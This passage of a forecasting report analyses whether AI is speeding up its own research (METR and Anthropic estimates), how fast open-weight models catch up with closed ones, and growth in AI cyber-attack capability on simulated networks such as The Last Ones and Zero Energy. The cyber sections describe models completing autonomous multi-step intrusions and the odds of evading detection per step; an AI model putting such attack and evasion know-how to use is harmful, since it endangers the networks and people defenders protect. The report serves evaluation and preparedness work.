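time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1.5 and one doubling takes six months, the next two take 4.8 and 3.8 months. If r is 0.7, they take 8.1 and 10.9 months. Better software speeds up research in both cases, but progress accelerates by itself only if r is above 1, when each doubling adds more than enough research effort to produce the next. Sytsma's model of rival economies depends on a similar test, whether the overall feedback is positive or negative.

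A company could estimate r from its own records. Toner and colleagues note that some companies measure how much less compute they need to reach a fixed training loss (a measure of a model's prediction errors). If that compute fell to a third while total research effort to date doubled, software quality would have tripled, or doubled about 1.6 times, so r would be about 1.6. This estimate leaves out improvements that don't affect training loss, such as teaching a model to use tools.

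The main reply to Eth and Davidson is that research needs experiments, experiments need chips, and the number of chips doesn't double when software does. Suppose that doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies research output by only 2^α, where α is below 1 because they share the same chips. The condition then becomes

α × r > 1

With r at 1.5 and α at 0.5, their product is 0.75 and progress slows down. Defenders of the explosion hypothesis reply that better software also reduces the compute that experiments need, which is true unless researchers have to run them at close to the size of the largest models. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to estimate how easily researchers can replace compute. One version of their analysis implied that they easily could, while another, which allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, implied that they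 hardly could.

In a paper that METR introduced in July 2026, Tom Cunningham of METR and colleagues modeled the same feedback and found that it wasn't yet strong enough to sustain itself. AI could still be speeding up research, because feedback below that threshold raises the rate of progress for a while. The feedback is also weaker while people do part of the research, since software that is twice as good doesn't double the number of people.

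### Public discoveries

If AI were speeding up research generally, discoveries should come faster. In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Cunningham and his colleague Nate Rush checked public records for a change in the rate of discovery around January 2026, counting discoveries whether or not anyone had credited AI. They used AI agents to collect and analyze the data and warn that some mistakes probably remain.

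| Field | Examples from the public record | Acceleration in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by August 5, 2026 | Sharp |
| Mathematics | New combinatorics papers rose from 377 in January to 743 in July; AI helped solve three problems from established lists | Some, but hard to measure |
| Algorithms | Seven series, including contests to train small models quickly and the strength of a chess program | Not clear |

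Algorithms matter most for AI progress, and none of the seven algorithm series had a clear change in slope. The chess program Stockfish has gained around 50 rating points a year since 2013. In the contest that METR used for its expenditure horizon, five contributions credited to AI accounted for a fairly small share of the total improvement. Cunningham and Rush call this somewhat puzzling, because other researchers had reported in January that a simple AI model improved on the best known result for every optimization problem they tried.

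Secrecy could explain a flat public record. AI companies have announced gains that never entered a public contest. For example, OpenAI credited GPT-5.6 Sol with helping to make text generation over 15 percent more efficient. Anthropic also limited how much the public version of Claude Fable 5 would help with building frontier models. A flat public record is therefore nearly as likely if companies are accelerating in private as if they aren't. Rising counts can also mislead. Companies and governments have spent heavily on using AI to find software flaws, which may explain some of the growth in known flaws, and lists of flaws that attackers had actually used grew much more slowly. Similarly, a doubling of mathematics papers doesn't mean that mathematical knowledge has doubled.

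### An earlier acceleration

AI progress has sped up before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score rose by about eight points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterward. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, April 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to ECI scores, METR time horizons and two indexes of its own, then compared how well each curve predicted later results.

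Three of the four measures had accelerated. The exception was an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. For the other three, the best fit was one straight line for earlier models and another for reasoning models, with a jump between them. The line for reasoning models was two to three times steeper. Epoch AI cautions that these three mostly measure programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, so the acceleration may not be general. A signpost based on ECI growth rising by half would have been triggered by reasoning models, which were a new method rather than a feedback loop.

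### Anthropic's twofold test

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company tests by asking whether AI has produced a sustained doubling in its pace of progress. In a public report in August 2026, it said AI had sped up its progress significantly, but by less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version, which METR read. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

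METR's estimate, from its autumn assessment inside Anthropic, uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR thought the 1.4 might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models were less tuned to benchmarks than others. The baseline period comes after the 2024 acceleration, so the faster growth since October 2025 would be a further increase.

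The case for a faster trend depends on unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026, so outsiders can't see most of the evidence. Mowshowitz concedes that a reader judging only by public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The public frontier on Epoch's index, the ECI, rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to August 2026, with no obvious change in pace. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch's depends mainly on mathematics at the high end. He would watch Anthropic's more closely because coding skills matter more for a feedback loop. That is reasonable, but Anthropic also has more opportunity to train its models for an index it runs itself.

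Whether Anthropic has passed its own twofold threshold depends on how much of the speed-up AI caused. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). At that share, AI would pass the threshold only if total progress were at least 2.25 times as fast, which is well inside METR's interval. Ajeya Cotra of METR reads the assessment and Anthropic's policy as implying that the company has already passed it. The two readings are close enough that the answer depends as much on how the threshold is defined as on the data, so the threshold is a weak basis for a trigger.

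METR had already criticized Anthropic's handling of such evidence in May, when it reviewed the company's February risk report and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion on automated research (METR, 2026). It considered the staff survey weak evidence and thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. In a statement printed after the autumn assessment in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but thought the company had made the right decision. He promised a report from Anthropic on where it stands against its own policy.

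Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry" and called on companies to slow down. Naam thinks records of real work inside OpenAI and Google are evidence against such self-improvement, because AI completes far shorter tasks there than benchmark trends imply, and the gap is growing every month.

Both could be right about the present, because Naam's evidence is about how long a task AI can finish reliably by itself, while METR found that Anthropic's gains came mostly from AI assisting people. An AI that can't be trusted to work alone for two days can still double the output of a researcher who checks its work every hour. Naam also uses little or no Anthropic data, because the company hasn't published records as detailed as OpenAI's. The disagreement is about what happens next. If further acceleration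 requires AI that can work alone for weeks, the slow growth Naam reports suggests that Anthropic's gain will level off.

### How long a doubling takes to show

Suppose ECI growth doubles overnight from 15 points a year to 30. The frontier then departs from its old trend by an extra 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month. As with the gaps between companies, only a departure of about five points or more stands out from the noise. In general,

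months to detect = 12 × departure needed / (new rate − old rate)

If growth doubles from 15 to 30 points a year, the frontier will be five points above trend after four months. But one unusually strong model could also produce the same gap, after which growth might return to 15 points a year. An analyst has to wait another four months to tell the two apart. By then the gap will be ten points if growth has doubled, but still about five if it came from a single jump.

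| New growth rate (points a year) | Months to a 5-point departure | Months to a 10-point departure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 24 |
| 30 | 4 | 8 |
| 45 | 2 | 4 |

A gradual change is harder to spot. If growth climbs steadily from 15 to 30 points a year over 12 months, scores take nearly ten months to move five points above the old trend, rather than the four months they take after a sudden jump. If companies withhold new models for three months, every figure in the table is three months longer for anyone who sees only public scores.

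METR dates the start of Anthropic's acceleration to October 2025 but published that estimate 13 months later, even though it had access to unreleased models. Definitions can add further delay. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a METR forecasting exercise, defined a threefold acceleration by the growth of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better software) over two years, though some forecasters still seemed to understand it differently. A two-year window rules out most one-time jumps, but a signpost defined that way can be met only after two years of fast progress.

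### What would settle the argument

Participants in the 2025 workshop on research automation repeatedly misunderstood each other because they expected automation to proceed in different ways. Toner and colleagues describe four of these views, which differ in the pace of progress and in the work left for people.

| Picture | Pace of AI progress | Work left for people |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Keeps rising as AI overcomes each bottleneck | Shrinks toward nothing |
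| Fizzle | Levels off early, because more research effort brings too little improvement | Shrinks |
| Amdahl's law | Rises, then hits a ceiling set by tasks AI can't do | The same few hard tasks |
| Expanding pie | May rise very fast | New kinds of task that AI can't yet do |

People who expect rapid AI progress and people who expect a plateau can both explain away contrary evidence. If a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, those who expect a plateau see a limit on its general ability, while those who expect rapid progress blame poor software tools and predict that the model will soon catch up. If AI automates more and more research tasks, those who expect rapid progress think each one will speed up the next. Those who expect a plateau reply that companies have automated the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, so rapid progress on those tasks only brings the plateau sooner.

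A twofold speed-up is consistent with all four pictures. Under Amdahl's law, if AI can help with 80 percent of the work, doing that part 2.7 times as fast doubles the overall speed, and the ceiling on the overall speed-up is five. Someone who believes in that ceiling and someone who expects an explosion should both have predicted something like METR's figure of 1.9. A speed-up of six would refute a ceiling of five, but a skeptic could then say that AI helps with 90 percent of the work and the ceiling is ten.

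Each side could fix this by committing to numbers in advance. Suppose those who expect an explosion put a 70 percent chance on AI progress running at three times its earlier pace for a full year before the end of 2028, and those who expect a plateau put the chance at 10 percent. The likelihood ratio for such a speedup is 7. An analyst who began with a 30 percent probability of an explosion would move to 75 percent if the speedup happened and about 13 percent if it didn't. Records of how researchers spend their time would help distinguish the other pictures. Evidence that they keep taking on new kinds of work would favor the expanding pie, while evidence that they are stuck on the same few tasks would favor Amdahl's law.

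Outside events could still make the test unreliable. If companies agreed to slow down, as Amodei has asked, slower growth would no longer be evidence of a bottleneck. According to Infobae, METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case comparing later growth with it would exaggerate the acceleration. A result strong enough to persuade both sides would also come late, since it requires a year of progress at three times the old pace.

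### Acting on an acceleration

Suppose growth doubles from 15 points a year to 30 one January, and to 60 the next January. An outsider who needs to see a ten-point departure from the old trend, and who sees each model three months late, detects the first doubling in month 11. A response that takes three months to agree on and nine to work then takes effect in month 23, when the frontier has gained 85 points, nearly six years of progress at the old rate. A government that could see internal scores and had agreed on its response beforehand would have it in effect by month 17, after a gain of 55 points. That is still more than three and a half years of progress at the old rate, so a measure that takes nine months to work is too slow in this case even with good information.

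Acting on the first five-point departure would save four months but cause more false alarms. Suppose growth would double in 90 percent of worlds with self-sustaining feedback and in 40 percent of other worlds, where a new training method or a larger model might cause the doubling. The likelihood ratio is then only 2.25, so seeing growth double would raise the probability of self-sustaining feedback from 30 percent to 49 percent. If evidence from inside the company could rule out half of those other causes, as METR's evidence on training compute may begin to do, the ratio would double and the probability would reach 66 percent.

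An analyst could correctly attribute the speed-up to AI and still be wrong about the regime. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research in mid-2026 fell short of self-sustaining feedback. If they are right, anyone who took Anthropic's faster progress as proof of a runaway takeoff would have been mistaken, even though AI was speeding up the research.

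## How quickly open models catch up

Even a company whose research is accelerating may keep a new capability to itself for only a few months. The diffusion lag is the time between a capability first appearing in a closed frontier model and appearing in an open-weight one. During the lag, a handful of companies decide who may use the capability, and they can monitor customers, block requests or withdraw the model. A strategist can use the lag to estimate how long a valuable capability will remain an advantage and how long others have to prepare for a dangerous one. It is also the most direct measure of whether rivals can copy a breakthrough quickly, which is the second question behind Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds.

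Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back. People can remove an open model's safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026. People don't all gain a new capability at the same time, because the largest open models need expensive servers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. A criminal group that can rent servers may therefore have a capability months before a hobbyist does.

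### From a year to about four months

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by about a year. DeepSeek-V2, by its count the first open model to match GPT-4, came out about 14 months after GPT-4.

Epoch AI's October 2025 study found a much shorter average lag of 3.5 months for the period since January 2023, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. For each ECI score, it measured how much later the best open model reached that score than the best closed model, then averaged the delays. An open model counted as caught up if its score was statistically indistinguishable from the closed model's, so DeepSeek-V2, with 125 points, matched GPT-4, with 126. At a given time, the best open model trailed the best closed one by an average of 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14.

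That method counts only the scores that open models have already reached. If three past leads lasted three, four and five months and a fourth has lasted eight so far, the average of the three that ended is four months. Including the fourth raises the average to at least five.

In its May 2026 study, Epoch AI switched to the day-by-day method it also used for the US–China gap and compared the best open model with the closed frontier from January 1 to May 28. The average lag was four months, and the average vertical gap was 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI describes this lag as slightly larger than the 2025 lag. The difference is weak evidence that open models were falling further behind, because four months is well inside the earlier interval and the two methods differ.

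Most of the mismatch between the two 2026 figures comes from Epoch AI's rule for catching up. At 15 points a year, a gap of 8 points amounts to 6.4 months. The 8 points are the difference between two best estimates. For the time lag, Epoch AI resampled its benchmark data many times, refitted the index each time, and treated an open model as level with an old leader if it won in at least 5 percent of the refits. An open model can pass that test while its best estimate is still a few points lower. When Epoch AI required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months.

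Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 shows how much the measured lag depends on the rule. It came out on April 20, 2026, and scored 151.6 in the May edition of the index, a score Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. Counting models within 2.5 points as equal shortens the lag to 4.3 months, measured from the release of GPT-5.2 Pro on December 11. With a tolerance of 3 points, the lag starts on February 5 and is 2.4 months. As with Qwen2-72B in 2024, a small tolerance matters so much because the frontier had barely moved.

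The strict rule suits a company that wants to know how long its advantage lasts, since customers will notice if a model is slightly worse. Someone preparing for misuse should prefer the lenient one, because a slightly worse model may still be dangerous.

As with the gap between developers, the date of measurement matters. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from Artificial Analysis that keeps one scale over time, and counted back from the day each model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind. If the lag at release stays the same and open models arrive at regular intervals,

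average lag = lag at release + half the time between open releases

If a new leading open model comes out every four months and each is two months behind at release, the lag grows from two months to six between releases and averages four. Reports written in the week of a big open release therefore tend to give a short lag.

Mozilla, which advocates open-source AI, estimates in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. The estimate uses METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks a model can complete. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could, and their time horizon doubled every 5.5 months. If it doubled every four months, as others have estimated, the same ratio would mean a lag of 3.2 months. Mozilla also found that open models' horizons were doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued,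 open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. That is a reason to distrust the trends, because open developers partly follow methods that closed developers found first.

### Cyber skills

The lag in the skills that worry governments most can differ from the lag on general indexes. In July 2026 AISI reported that the open models GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months before them. In its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

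AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each, and on a set of simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish without help. One of these attacks, on a corporate network, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks and almost seven on the simulated networks. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model that stalls partway through an attack lacks a cyber skill or can't sustain a long plan.

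The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a long run on one of these networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could still spend less with an open model that needs several times as many attempts.

In October, Epoch AI published a result from its Cyber ECI, a version of its index for cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open model, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, scored at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. This doesn't show that the cyber lag grew after July, because AISI and Epoch AI used different tests and different models.

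GLM-5.2 is a better case for comparing tests because several groups measured it. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated its lag from Artificial Analysis's general index in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers general ability and cyber skills separately.

| Source | What it measured | Closed model at the same level | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
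| yaroslavvb | General ability | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI | Cyber skills | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Nearly 7 months |

The two estimates of the lag in general ability differ more than the two for cyber skill. Two governments tested independently and both found that open models lag by four months on most cyber work. A defender should probably plan on four months, and allow a few more for attacks that a model has to carry out alone from start to finish.

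### Public tests and private ones

The measured lag depends on the kind of benchmark testers use, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones. In 2026, researchers compared open and closed models on nine public and eight private benchmarks. For each score, typically in steps of five percentage points, they measured the time between the first closed model to reach it and the first open one. Around mid-year, open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. On both kinds, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown since.

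CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 point the same way. Z.ai placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test, CAISI scored it at 75 percent and GPT-5.5 at 81. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. GPT-5.5's odds of success were about 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public test and 5 times on the private one. Part of that difference may come from PortBench being harder, because strong models get similar scores on easy tests even when the questions are private.

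The lag is even longer on WeirdML, a private benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) reports that open models needed more than a year to match GPT-4 on it. Eleven months after OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, open models still hadn't matched it. By contrast, R1 reached the same frontier in 130 days on Raschka's index and was only about five weeks behind on Epoch's later scores. WeirdML is a single benchmark with few data points, and its organizers call their conclusions tentative.

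Open models may look worse than they are, mostly on private tests, because of how testers run them. Testers who want to keep their questions secret avoid sending them to a Chinese developer's own service, so they often run the model through another company that promises not to store the data. These companies sometimes serve a model with subtle faults that lower its scores.

Faulty hosting can't explain GLM-5.2's poor result on PortBench in CAISI's assessment, because CAISI downloaded the weights, ran them on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check for errors. Faulty hosting may still account for some of the difference elsewhere.

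Closed models' benchmark scores may also be inflated. OpenAI has had access to part of the FrontierMath benchmark, and testers have had to send supposedly private ARC-AGI questions to companies' servers to test closed models. Either kind of exposure would raise closed models' scores and make the lag look too long. Still, the evidence best supports a lag in general ability of more than the four months on Epoch's index, probably six months or more, and a shorter lag for skills that many developers train for.

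Artificial Analysis provided a rough test of this view in autumn 2026, when it rebuilt its main index so that companies can't train on most of it, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. On September 1, the best open model had trailed the closed leader by three points. In late November, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the rebuilt index and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, a gap of 18 points. Secrecy accounts for only part of the increase, because the rebuilt index also includes new kinds of test and Anthropic had released stronger models in the meantime.

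### What else moves the lag

The lag can change without any developer becoming better or worse at AI research. Distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger one, is the most disputed cause. Many in the industry believe it explains much of Chinese companies' progress, though several of those companies deny it. *GLM-5.3*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, offers a simpler explanation for Z.ai's success, crediting the company's skill and noting that it has worked on this line of models longer than almost anyone.

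A distilled model is as useful to an attacker as one that a company developed unaided, so how a model was made doesn't matter for estimating preparation time. But a follower's reliance on distillation strongly affects forecasts of the next lag, because such a follower can catch up only after the leader makes a model available to imitate, and it will fall behind if the leader cuts off access.

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic strengthened its defenses against distillation in October 2026 and that closed developers increasingly hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful to imitators. According to the article, tighter rules on renting chips had also reportedly led Z.ai to delay releases, and Chinese models could lag by up to nine months. That figure is a conditional estimate with no published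 method. Raschka's measurement of a 93-day lag, published less than a week later, covers models trained before most of these restrictions could take effect.

The measured lag also depends on whether it is counted to a model's announcement or to the release of its weights. In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back its weights for two weeks to work on safety, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service in mid-July and promised the weights for the end of the month. A two-week difference is more than a tenth of a four-month lag.

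A developer may also stop publishing weights altogether. Alibaba, long one of the main open developers, kept its Qwen 4 model closed. The measured lag would jump if the leading open developer did the same, even though its models would be as good as before. The lag can shorten just as suddenly when a company starts publishing, as Amazon did with a large model called Ergo in December.

Closed developers can make the lag look shorter by holding back their best models. Claude Mythos Preview and its successor, for example, don't count toward the public frontier that open models have to reach. If a company uses a model privately for three months before releasing it, and an open model matches it four months after the release, the measured lag is four months but the capability was exclusive for seven. The extra three months help defenders only if they also have access, as Anthropic's partners did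 with Mythos Preview.

Each cause leaves different traces, so an analyst can partly separate them.

| Cause | Effect on the measured lag | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Shortens it | Whether several followers slow down together when closed companies restrict access |
| Late release of weights | Lengthens it | When the developer first offered the model to anyone |
| A developer stops publishing weights | Lengthens it suddenly | Scores of that developer's closed models |
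| Closed models held back | Shortens it | When the company's own staff began using each model |

The first check is the least reliable. In autumn 2026 the United States tightened its chip rules at about the same time as Anthropic strengthened its defenses, so either could cause a slowdown among Chinese developers. Looking at developers that had plenty of chips but still relied on distillation might help separate the two causes, but outsiders seldom know which developers those are. The other three checks need only dates and scores, and companies could easily publish the dates. If the lag changes, scores on private tests change too, and none of these causes explains it, open developers have probably become better or worse at research.

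### The overlap with the US–China gap

The best open models in 2026 were mostly Chinese and the best closed ones were American, so the lag of open models and the gap between the two countries were nearly the same measurement. By strict counting, Epoch AI put open models six months behind in early 2026, and the average gap between the United States and China in the first seven months of the year was also about six months.

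If both numbers fall, an analyst should count that as roughly one piece of evidence, because a single strong model from Moonshot would lower both. Such a model would be weak evidence that open models or Chinese companies in general are catching up. The numbers will diverge if more Chinese companies follow Alibaba in keeping their best models closed, or if American companies release better open models.

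They also call for different policies. Export controls may slow Chinese developers, but they don't stop an American company from publishing weights. On December 3, 2026, Raschka found the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind the frontier, compared with 93 days for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If every Chinese open model had disappeared that day, the lag would have grown by less than three months. To lengthen it further, the US government would have had to restrict open releases at home. It had recently considered a ban but, according to Mozilla, decided against it.

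### Warning time and false alarms

Nobody knows in advance how long open models will take to match a new capability in a closed model. The lag is a trailing indicator because it can be measured only once an open model has caught up, when the time for preparation is over. The early signal is the capability's appearance in a closed model, and past lags help to estimate how much time is left.

Suppose a new closed model can find serious flaws in widely used software. Testers need a month to confirm this ability, and companies need six months to repair the most important programs. If open models catch up in five months, companies would have to start repairs a month before the closed model comes out, so the warning time is minus two months. If open models take nine months, the warning time is plus two months. Public and private tests disagree about how long open models take, and which tests are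 right determines whether defenders can wait for confirmation or have to start repairs based on a forecast.

Past lags may also be a poor guide to the next one. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI cautions that its lag figure of four to seven months doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. A lag of that length would have put an equivalent open model between August and November. Each month without one raises the minimum lag but doesn't show when an open model will catch up.

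A single strong release is the most common false alarm. In July 2024 Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, which Epoch AI rates as level with the best closed model of the time, so the lag was briefly zero. Seven weeks later OpenAI released its first reasoning models and the lag returned. A government that had concluded in August that no lead could last would have changed strategy just before a new lead began. A trigger set at 70 days on Raschka's measure would have fired when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November and stopped within a week. Averaging over several months, as Epoch AI does, prevents such errors but delays the signal.

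A long lag can also be falsely reassuring. It may reflect a delayed release or a company's decision to stop publishing, and either can change in a day. If someone stole a closed model's weights, the lag would end immediately for the thief, and for everyone if the thief published them. An average lag calculated from ordinary releases doesn't account for that risk.

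## Growth in AI cyber-attack capability

A short diffusion lag is more dangerous when closed models are improving quickly, and their cybersecurity skills improved very quickly during 2026. AISI repeatedly raised its forecasts, and progress still exceeded them, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian news report on AISI's December results. But most of the evidence comes from simulated networks that nobody was defending, so it is good evidence that AI's attacking skill is growing but much weaker evidence about how real attacks would go.

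### How AISI measures cyber skill

AISI's cyber time horizon works much like METR's, using security tasks and an 80 percent success rate. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the tasks are small, self-contained exercises in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. The easiest suit a data analyst who knows little about security, and the hardest need more than ten years' experience.

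AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest, which makes much of the scale a matter of judgment. On that scale, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. AISI estimates the doubling time by fitting an exponential curve to the best models at each date.

AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. This keeps results comparable from year to year, but the limit is low. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the number of tokens a model needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a person would need. A one-hour task takes millions of tokens and a week of work takes billions, so the limit cuts off the longest tasks first. A model may fail one of these because it ran out of tokens, even if it had the skill to finish.

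### A trend that went out of date in three months

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 its internal estimate was 4.7 months, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. AISI published that figure in May. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had come out in April, and both were well above either trend.

The February estimate had looked solid because leaving out any one model kept it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But that range measures how well past models agree with one another, so it is no guide to whether the next one will depart from the pattern.

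Small changes in doubling time matter a great deal to planners. If a government wants hospitals to replace their oldest computer systems before the horizon rises sixteenfold, for instance from 30 minutes to eight hours, the deadline is four doublings away, so lengthening the doubling time by one month gives hospitals four more months.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time to a sixteenfold rise |
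|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times | 32 months |
| February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 19 months |
| February trend, 60 percent steeper | 2.9 months | 17 times | 12 months |

The government would have lost 13 months of its schedule between November and February without changing its own plans. The last row is an illustration based on AISI's July finding about token limits. For models from the past year, the trend was about 60 percent steeper with 50 million tokens per attempt than with 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of a larger budget. The best models had a time horizon of roughly two hours with the small budget and 14 hours with the large one. AISI didn't convert the steeper trend into a doubling time, and the February figure covers a longer period, so the 2.9-month doubling time in the last row is only a rough guide.

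The small budget is better for comparing models over time, but the large one is closer to what an attacker would use. At the prices AISI used in July, 50 million tokens cost well under $100 with Claude Opus 4.6, too little to deter a criminal.

Two other series support a doubling time of four to six months up to early 2026. AISI calculated 4.2 months from METR's software tasks, excluding Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that worked with ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019. Neither series includes models from the second half of 2026, and AISI had not listed a newer doubling time of its own by late November.

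### Simulated networks

Short tasks test one skill at a time, but a real intrusion can take dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step, 20-hour attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network. AISI also used this range to compare open and closed models.

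AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May AISI reported that a newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

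The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still come out at least that far ahead by luck nearly one time in five. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

AISI said that neither simulation had active defenders or defensive tools, and that models were not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. It therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access.

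Even a modest defense could greatly change the results. If a security team had a 5 percent chance of detecting and shutting out a model at each of the 32 steps, a model that never made a mistake would finish only 19 percent of its attempts (0.95³²). With a 1 percent chance per step, it would finish 72 percent. In the simulation, a model can also retry without consequences. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts has a 66 percent chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, but on a real network the first failure might alert the defenders and spoil the later tries.

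AISI's next major test, Zero Energy, was harder. It is a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On December 1 AISI announced that two models had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates "Critical" for cyber capability, succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol, from mid-2026, never succeeded.

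This is the strongest evidence of growth so far, but it is weak evidence of what the models could do against a defended network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the simulated machines ran automatic protection software, but no human or AI team responded to what it found. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the researchers intended, according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. However, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

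In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the company Irregular tested the model on current commercial software and hardware, again without planted flaws. The model succeeded at 63 percent of the easiest challenges, up from 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI also found a large jump between these two models using different tests, so its setup error is unlikely to explain its whole result.

### Epoch AI's cyber index

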